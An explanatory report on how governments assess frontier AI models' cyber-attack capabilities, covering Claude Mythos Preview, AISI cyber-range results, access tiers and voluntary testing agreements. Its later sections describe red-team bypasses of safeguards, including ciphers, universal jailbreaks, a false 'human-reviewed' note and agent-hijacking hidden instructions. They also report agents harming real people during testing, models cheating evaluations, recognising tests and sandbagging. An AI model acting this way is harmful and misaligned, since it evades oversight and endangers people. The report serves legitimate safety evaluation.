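# How governments get technical information about AI models with offensive capabilities

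## What are offensive AI capabilities, and why do governments depend on developers to learn about them?

An AI model has an offensive capability if it can carry out an attack or give real help to someone who is carrying one out. These attacks are mostly cyberattacks, in which an intruder breaks into computer systems to steal data, spy or do damage. The models best at this are general-purpose systems that also write software, summarise documents and answer questions. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Governments want to know what these models can do because they have power grids and ministries to protect, and because some run their own cyber operations. They usually have to ask the developer, the company that trained the model and controls access to it.

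Most break-ins depend on a flaw in software, which security engineers call a vulnerability. A working method of using that flaw is called an exploit. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an example. Someone who reads through a program and finds a line that would let an outsider corrupt the computer's memory has found a vulnerability. Developing the exploit means working out the precise input that crashes the program or makes it run the attacker's own code. A real intrusion needs both, and then a good deal of further work inside the network.

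Developers use safeguards to keep these skills from people who would misuse them. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate filters that detect and block dangerous output, and close the accounts of known attackers. The model still has the skills, so a tester who wants to measure them has to get around the safeguards or persuade the developer to switch them off. This measurement is called evaluation. In cybersecurity, it is often done with a capture-the-flag challenge, where the tester hides a piece of text in a vulnerable system and the model has to break in and read it. A harder test uses a cyber range, an imitation network of several machines on which the model must string many steps together.

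Attack and defence draw on the same skill. A bank's security team and a criminal gang can both ask a model to find flaws in a program. Even an exploit helps defenders, since it proves that a suspected flaw is real and worth fixing. A developer that blocks every such request therefore also blocks the people who fix the flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes this dilemma.

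An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, but a defender who finds one has to confirm it, tell whoever maintains the software, wait for a patch and get it installed everywhere. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as a result. Software makers issued patches at record rates that summer, but by September no comparable rise in attacks was visible. Much may depend on whether attackers or defenders get a capable model first, and on how long they have it before the other side does.

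### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the preceding weeks its staff had used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

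Anthropic described three of them. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. OpenBSD is an operating system that runs many firewalls and has a reputation for security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without flagging it. In the third, the model chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. The maintainers had already fixed all of these. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

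Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of making a general release. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days. It reasoned that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have equally capable models, so defenders should use the time before then. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output, and planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model.

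The launch partners include no government body. The announcement mentions governments only briefly, saying that Anthropic had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defence, and was ready to help them assess the risks.

According to *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, and checking, disclosing and patching them had become the slow part of the work. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved the existing members into a new programme, which has three tiers of access and takes applications from security professionals.

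### AISI's test on a simulated company network

Anthropic had an interest in how people saw its model, which makes measurements by outsiders valuable. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, provided some. It had built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as extracting sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model starts with access to the network and has to scout the machines, exploit flaws, steal login credentials, move from one computer to the next and work out how unfamiliar programs function. The attack has 32 steps in nine groups, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours.

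AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also the first model to go from start to finish, which it did in three of the ten attempts. If each of those counts as 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18, only a little more than Opus 4.6. The advance is therefore mostly in the complete runs, which are the ones that matter to a defender.

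The range was easier to attack than a well-run company's network because it had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network, but that the test could not show how it would do against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure gave little information about its skill with industrial equipment.

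A month later the figures had changed, although Anthropic had announced no new model. AISI had received a newer checkpoint, a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Epoch AI identifies it as the one Glasswing's partners received on 7 April. If that is right, AISI's first published figures were for a weaker version than the one some fifty organisations already had.

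The size of the jump depends on which skill is measured. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The evidence is less clear for finding flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

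AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two later models, both from OpenAI, beat the institute's hardest range in every completed run. That network has stronger security controls, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so members of the public using them should not get the same results.

### What only the developer knows

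AISI could produce these numbers because Anthropic and OpenAI let it use the models. Without that consent, governments can learn very little about what a model can do. Outsiders can see the large data centre needed to train a frontier model and estimate its power supply, but the building looks much the same whatever its chips are computing. The finished model is a file on the company's servers, and outsiders cannot query it without permission. The company also holds the records of who has used the model and for what. Many of Glasswing's partners had been working with Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it.

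According to Bengio and colleagues, developers across the industry know what data went into their models, what safety problems came up during training and how the models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this information private. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets or the security of the model. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Outsiders cannot learn these things by building a copy, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

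General release solves only part of the problem, because anyone can then pay to use the model, but only with the safeguards on. A refusal to write an exploit is poor evidence that the model could not write one. Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which third parties, using better supporting software, reportedly got better performance from a model than its pre-release tests had shown. Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone, including a government or an attacker, can download the model, remove the safeguards and test it without asking permission.

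Published research also goes out of date quickly, so a government that waits for it will tend to read about the previous generation of models. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. This was a fair reading of the public evidence, but two months later Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack in simulation. AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models complete on their own, based on how long human experts would need for them. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The models of that spring exceeded even the faster trend.

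Governments also can't safely rely on the developer's word alone. When Anthropic made its announcement, sceptics suspected exaggeration, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests. Epoch AI later found that part of the disagreement arose because some published comparisons had used the earlier and weaker of the two checkpoints. Epoch published its own assessment, based on public evidence, in June, two months after the partners had started work with the stronger version. A government without access to the model could hardly have assessed it much better or sooner.

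Governments face the same problem with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, where even developers find the facts harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testers can watch a whole cyberattack on a cyber range without harming anyone, but no lawful experiment lets a novice build a real weapon with a model's help. Researchers therefore rely on written questions and partial substitutes, and developers sometimes withhold the results as too sensitive. Much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons is a state secret, so developers need the government's help too. Someone making a pathogen also needs materials such as synthetic DNA, and suppliers can screen the orders, whereas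 a person with a working exploit needs little more than a computer. But a software maker can often patch a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer.

### The government bodies that try to find out

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the civilian Department of Commerce, tests frontier models and is the developers' usual technical contact in the government. The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, a 2026 presidential order, the NSA's director decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".

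Britain's AISI has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023 and works closely with the NCSC, which advises British organisations on defending themselves. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. The European Union's AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

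## What kinds of technical information can a developer share, and what does each reveal?

A developer can give officials a short briefing, let them inspect the numbers inside the model, or choose something in between. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject into model access (what testers can do with the model), model information (what the company tells them about it) and evaluation time frame (how long they have). A lot of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. Testers with only a week don't have time to use extensive documentation. And a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, is very hard to find by sending queries, even for someone who has all the training data.

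Information that helps an outside tester judge a model may also help a competitor copy it or an attacker misuse it. Sharing it also takes up the developer's staff time.

### Briefings and the developer's own test results

In a briefing, officials learn that a new model is coming, roughly how it compares with the last one and what the company plans to do with it. That is enough for them to decide whether to pay attention, and the company reveals little except its release plans. But the officials can't check any of it. An attestation, a formal yes-or-no assurance, commits the company a little further. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An assurance like this can rule out a known conflict without disclosing the results.

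A test score means little unless the developer also explains how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. Some developers report only results with safeguards on, which understates how dangerous the model would be if someone got around them. Full transcripts let a government's experts see whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test was broken, but they cover only what the company chose to test and share. Transcripts can also contain attack methods or details of specific pathogens, so Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting them and giving the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

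The company can add background on the training data, the tools and instructions that the released product will have, and its safeguards. For training data, the minimum would be a list of the dangerous topics included or filtered out. A fuller account would give the proportion of such material and an estimate of how much got past the filters. This helps testers guess where to look, though knowing that a model was trained on a subject doesn't establish what it can do with it. Developers closely guard the makeup of their training data. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had gone beyond the minimum.

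### Querying the model, with and without safeguards

With ordinary query access, testers send the model text and read its responses, usually through an API, an interface that lets their own programs use the model over the internet. Researchers call this black-box access because everything inside the model stays hidden. Testers can ask questions that the developer never thought of and find out what a customer, or a criminal posing as one, could get from the product. The developer reveals little beyond an early look at the model. However, the model's safeguards can cut a test short. If the model refuses at step 12 of a 32-step attack, the tester learns nothing about the remaining 20 steps.

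A developer can share a version of the model with reduced safeguards, so that refusals and filters don't hide what it can do. The developer may supply a "helpful-only" model, which never went through the training that teaches refusals, or let testers switch off the filters on the model's inputs and outputs. The tests then show what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or found a reliable way past its safeguards. They don't show how hard those safeguards are to bypass, so a government needs to test the protected version too.

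For that second job, testers benefit from knowing how the safeguards work. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with design details, known weaknesses and the scores the filters assign to each message. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government testers found ways to hide requests in ciphers and also found "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat the safeguards across many requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen their protections.

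Sharing this carries more security risk than allowing ordinary queries. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a real cyberattack, and a leaked list of filter weaknesses would help others do the same. Honest testers can also have accidents. AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. It had given the agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened, and resumed most of its testing by 1 October.

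### The model's written reasoning

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers often show the public only a summary. The full version helps a tester work out why a run failed. A model that tried three wrong approaches and gave up may lack the skill, while one that wrote that it shouldn't help is probably more capable than its score suggests. A tester may also find that the model noticed it was being tested. The company's main worry about sharing the full version is that a competitor could use it to train its own model.

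A model's reasoning text is an incomplete record of what happens inside it, and it may be losing value as evidence. Across their pre-release tests, AISI researchers have tracked the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving model through its actions or its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A government that accepts reasoning text in place of deeper access may have to reassess whether it is enough for each new model.

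### Changing the model and looking inside it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Testers who choose the examples can train away refusals or teach the model to use a hacking tool it has used poorly. This may reveal abilities that instructions alone did not, and it gives a better estimate of the worst case. It matters most for open-weight models and those that customers can fine-tune. Testers can't be sure where an ability came from, because their examples may have taught part of it. The examples are also a security risk for the developer, because attackers could use a leaked set to remove the model's safeguards.

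Testers can also ask for log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token before picking one. If the model would give a dangerous short answer once in a thousand tries, a tester who sees only answers might need thousands of queries to notice, whereas the probabilities reveal it almost at once. They help less with a long attack, which can succeed in many different ways. Outsiders can also use log-probabilities to work out details of the model's design, such as its size. Charnock and colleagues class log-probabilities and fine-tuning as grey-box access, meaning a limited view of the model's internals or a limited ability to change it.

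White-box access lets testers read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and its gradients, which show how small internal changes would alter the output. At the deepest level, testers can also inspect the weights, the model's trained parameters. With white-box access, they can look for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could, or alter the activations to see whether a hidden skill appears. These methods have worked well on open-weight models, but according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model by January 2026. Interpreting a model's internal data is also difficult, and failing to find signs of sandbagging doesn't prove that there is none.

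The weights are the most valuable thing a frontier developer owns, and anyone who copies them has the model permanently. Even access to activations and gradients might let a skilled outsider reconstruct parts of it. Testers can work without the weights leaving the company, by sending instructions to the developer's servers or working at its offices. They can also use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip where a test can run without the tester seeing the weights or the developer seeing the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

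### Elicitation: getting a model to show what it can do

Testers who have access to a model still have to get it to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. A model that fails with a one-line instruction may succeed with better instructions, a command line, somewhere to keep notes and permission to try again. Testers spend much of their time reading failed runs, working out what went wrong and changing the set-up. An attacker with months to spend can do the same, so a quick test tends to understate what an attacker could achieve with the model.

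The token limit in a test can matter as much as the quality of the set-up. In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular tested recent models with far higher limits than evaluators usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes attempts of up to 50 million tokens, with a tool that condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. The models solved another 8% or so of AISI's tasks when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate. AISI estimated that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If a government's threshold for concern were 20%, the token limit would then determine whether that model crossed it.

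Later tests showed that a larger token budget also lets models handle longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. At the frontier, the same change raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. AISI's 4.7-month estimate of the doubling time came from tests with the smaller budget, and the trend for models of the past year is about 60% steeper with the larger one.

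A larger token budget doesn't always raise a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports on a joint testing exercise, found that two models had nearly all their successes in the first 2.5 million of 5 million tokens. AISI saw similar plateaus in older models, which tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget raised scores on a set of hacking challenges, but by very different amounts from task to task. On a test of defensive investigation, the best model used about a tenth of the tokens that some weaker ones did. Evaluators can plot the score against the budget to see whether it has levelled off. If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a minimum.

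Models can also respond to the test itself. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which could lead testers to miss a dangerous ability. Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that reaches the goal through a loophole in the test hasn't shown that it can carry out the attack. Testers therefore have to read the transcripts before they count a success. A success checked this way is much stronger evidence than a failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a completed task proves the model can do at least that much under the conditions of the test.

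### What ten failed attempts prove

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a certain attack on each independent attempt, and a tester makes ten attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%. When that happens, the tester reports that the model couldn't do it.

A tester who has seen ten straight failures can also calculate how high the model's true success rate might be. The usual method is to find the success rate at which that result would happen just 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives p of about 0.26, so ten failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that succeeds in roughly one in four attempts.

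| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% | Highest true rate compatible with no successes (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 30 | 79% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |

A 5% success rate may be enough for an attacker. Over 59 independent attempts, it gives a 95% chance of getting in at least once, as long as the failures don't set off an alarm that ends the campaign.

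Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack on AISI's simulated company network in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If it is 30%, a tester with time for only three attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no complete run, which would leave them with no evidence that the model could finish the attack.

Governments can usually afford to run more attempts. On AISI's shorter tasks, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a hundred attempts at one task would cost about $1,000. The long network attack costs more. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* roughly estimates $880 for each Mythos Preview run, or $88,000 for a hundred. A government can afford that for a few important tests. It can also run many attempts at once if the developer's usage limits allow.

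A tester with days instead of weeks mainly lacks the time to find out that the set-up was wrong. The 3% in the table applies only to the set-up that produced the hundred failures. AISI found that no model could finish its network attack with a limit below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 20 million, a hundred attempts would presumably all have failed, and the tester would have put the success rate below 3%, even though Mythos Preview could finish the attack with a higher limit. More attempts with the same limit would not correct the mistake. Someone has to read the transcripts, suspect the limit, raise it and run the test again.

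Charnock and colleagues find that testers with three weeks or less mostly use public benchmarks and simple instructions, because they don't have time to build new tests or repair broken ones. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but testers of some models have had a week or less. Longer access takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change during testing, so that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

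A tester with only a few days can use the time better by concentrating on a few dangerous tasks. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that continues testing only where the result is still uncertain. Log-probabilities can also reduce the number of attempts needed. Even so, a few days of testing can often show that a model can do something, but seldom that it can't. A report of "no evidence" after a short test should state the number of attempts, the token limit and whether the safeguards were on.

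### The flaws a model has found

A developer can share a list of the vulnerabilities its model has found in other people's software. The list shows which systems an attacker with a similar model could break into today, which is some of what a government most needs to know. It is also good evidence of the model's ability, because experts can check each flaw against the program. It doesn't show how many flaws the model missed or how much the search cost.

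Until software makers release patches, attackers could also use such a list to break into systems. The developer has to trust the government to keep the list safe, and to use it for defence if that is why it was shared. Software makers may object if a government learns of flaws in their products before they do, particularly if that government runs its own cyber operations. Sharing a cryptographic hash, like those Anthropic published in April, avoids these problems, but a ministry cannot use a hash to find out whether its own computers are at risk.

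### Who uses the model inside the company

A model can matter to a government long before its release, because the developer's staff may already be using it to write code, run experiments or produce training data for its successor. AISI wrote in October 2026 that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out its plans for dealing with them. A test scheduled just before release comes too late for these risks.

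Charnock, Moreno and colleagues say developers should reveal how an internal model's abilities differ from those of the public one, for example whether it is much better at cyberattacks. Developers should also report what tasks the internal model does, how long it works without human direction, what share of the company's computing power for running models it uses, and roughly how many employees can use it and how senior they are. A government could use this information to judge how far public models lag behind the most advanced ones, and how many people could misuse the internal model. The information would not measure the model's abilities precisely, and competitors could learn from it what the company is working on. News of a sudden shift of computing power to internal use might also prompt rivals to speed up.

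To limit the burden, they pick out four disclosures as the most important:

- how the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards apply to it
- what worrying behaviour the company watches for, and how it would respond
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews

The four items do not include the number of people with access, which is an important omission for a government worried about a rogue employee or a foreign agent. The proposed report would come out every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, with a general version for the public and the sensitive details for regulators and trusted evaluators.

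They concede that an outsider can hardly verify such a report without seeing the models. Since then, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared private information on how they used and monitored the models. The companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw at any point before approving the use of their information. The report covers the danger of AI agents acting without permission, not their usefulness to foreign hackers, but a government could ask for the same materials.

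### How the company protects the weights

Safeguards on the public product don't restrict a spy who has copied the model's weights. A government therefore needs to know who can access the weights, from which machines, and whether the company would notice someone copying them. If protection is weak, officials have to assume that a hostile state could soon have any capability the tests find. Even reassuring answers don't rule out that the weights have already been stolen.

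Information about a developer's defences is awkward to share, since a detailed description would also help a thief. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of public reports and sending them through secure channels. A description also shows only what the company believes about its defences. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal security and its monitoring of AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A government can learn more from this kind of test than from a policy document, but the outside tester also learns what the company would least like to see leak.

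### How much access is enough?

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues group access into three levels. At the lowest level, testers get at least 20 business days of black-box access, including to reduced-safeguard versions and the chain of thought, along with some basic information. This might suit a minor update. The middle level adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own tests, for models that may be much more capable than the last. The highest level adds activations, gradients, full internal test reports and more time, for when the decision to release depends on the result. They consider the middle level "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. Testers who got only a week with a model therefore had less time than even the lowest level provides.

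Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the company as a whole. Auditors would see records of how it uses its computing power, reports of past incidents, meeting notes and the reasons for important decisions, and would interview staff. They would read the most sensitive documents on company premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements, as lawyers and accountants do before a merger. The proposal's four levels of assurance differ mainly in how much auditors must rely on the company's own claims.

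| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some documents and interviews | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
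| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and only the first level was practical in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level for frontier AI in general and, soon, the second level for the leading companies. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such assessments and could gain from demand for them, but the limits they describe at each level are consistent with the evidence from testing. An auditor at the first level might truthfully report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the model helps with new kinds of cyberattack.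 But if the auditor tried each task only ten times, the model might still succeed at some tasks one time in five.

At the higher levels, auditors would also check whether the company had left anything out. They would compare its computing records with the models it had declared, since a large amount of unexplained computing could point to an undeclared model. They would pick logs at random instead of accepting the company's selection, and offer employees a protected way to report omissions. If the company refused a request without a good reason, they would count that against it.

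Brundage and colleagues mainly envision private auditors, but they expect the fourth level to need governments, partly because it requires secret information. In October 2024, AISI gave a similar reason for testing models itself, saying that state evaluators can bring national security expertise to the work. An intelligence agency may know which systems its adversaries are trying to break into and which methods they lack. It can then test a model for those methods without telling the developer why they matter.

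## How do voluntary testing agreements between developers and governments work?

Most government testing of frontier models happens because the developer has agreed to it. The agreement is usually a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what both parties intend to do, and normally neither can enforce it in court. The developer offers the government's testers early access to its models, and the testers tell the developer what they find. Either side can end the arrangement.

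### How AISI came to test models by consent

Voluntary testing agreements date back to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed there with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI that governments would help test the next generation of models before and after release. Each government would ensure that models developed in its own country were tested. It would share the results with other countries where people would use the models, but only when it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Other countries might therefore receive test results, but they had no right of access to the models themselves.

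Britain launched AISI at the summit as the AI Safety Institute, with no power to demand models from developers. In a 2024 report described in Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a parliamentary committee found that the institute had failed to get some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any companies that had refused.

AISI's access grew after that. In October 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models, all in voluntary collaboration with their developers (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the answer). According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Narayan had said by July 2026 that AISI was getting early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not mention Meta or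 xAI, which had also joined the Bletchley statement.

It is hard to find out whether a developer has refused to give AISI early access to a model. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given for its Gemini 3 model. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Narayan declined to provide a "running commentary" on such matters, citing commercial and security sensitivities. So when AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing serious, found something too sensitive to publish or never had access to the model.

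A company can also stop giving access, as Anthropic did when it withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1, from British pre-release testing (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that can compel access (summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). Narayan has not ruled out legislation.

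### What the American agreements cover

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release and work with the companies on measuring and reducing risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding.

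The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated the earlier ones. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". In 2024 NIST presented the work as safety research, but its *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* puts national security first and adds that the agreements help officials understand the state of international AI competition.

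The government has not disclosed the agreements in detail. The fullest public account of their terms is one row of a table in slides that NIST (2026) presented in March. It lists three things that CAISI gets from its memoranda:

- privileged access to models before and after deployment
- confidential sharing of test results, to improve safeguards and testing methods
- a waiver of the company's terms of service, so that testers may try to break the safeguards

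The waiver matters because developers normally forbid customers to attack their safeguards and may close the accounts of those who try. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to hand over an unreleased model, but it also keeps most of the results from the public and other governments.

The public terms leave out much that would show how strong the agreements are. They don't specify how many days CAISI gets before a release or whether a company must submit every major model. Nor do they specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that CAISI can advise a company to change a model or delay it but can't order it to. (Executive Order 14409 created a separate review later in 2026.)

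The number of agreements was unclear before May. The March slides list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA" (GSA buys goods and services for the federal government). This could mean three agreements with developers, two of them publicly known, or one with each kind of partner listed.

The content of the agreements probably varies by company too. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces agreements with both CAISI and AISI and mentions testing of the company's frontier models, but gives most of its space to joint research, which is quite different from handing over an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Microsoft plans to work with CAISI on shared datasets and more repeatable ways of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. It will also work with AISI to study how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations.

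### What testers get in practice

NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate accounts of what they had shared with the two institutes.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers a range of model versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an easy version and then adapt it to harder ones. The two sides were in contact every day at critical times. The testers found that they could get material past Anthropic's filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Another of their attacks led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

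OpenAI went further in some respects. For work on biological misuse, it gave AISI the written reasoning of its monitors, which are separate models that check conversations for signs of danger. It also stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, testers needed sophisticated methods to beat the whole system, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the methods worked.

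CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and logs in to websites for its user. It found two new flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The testers combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the AI, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

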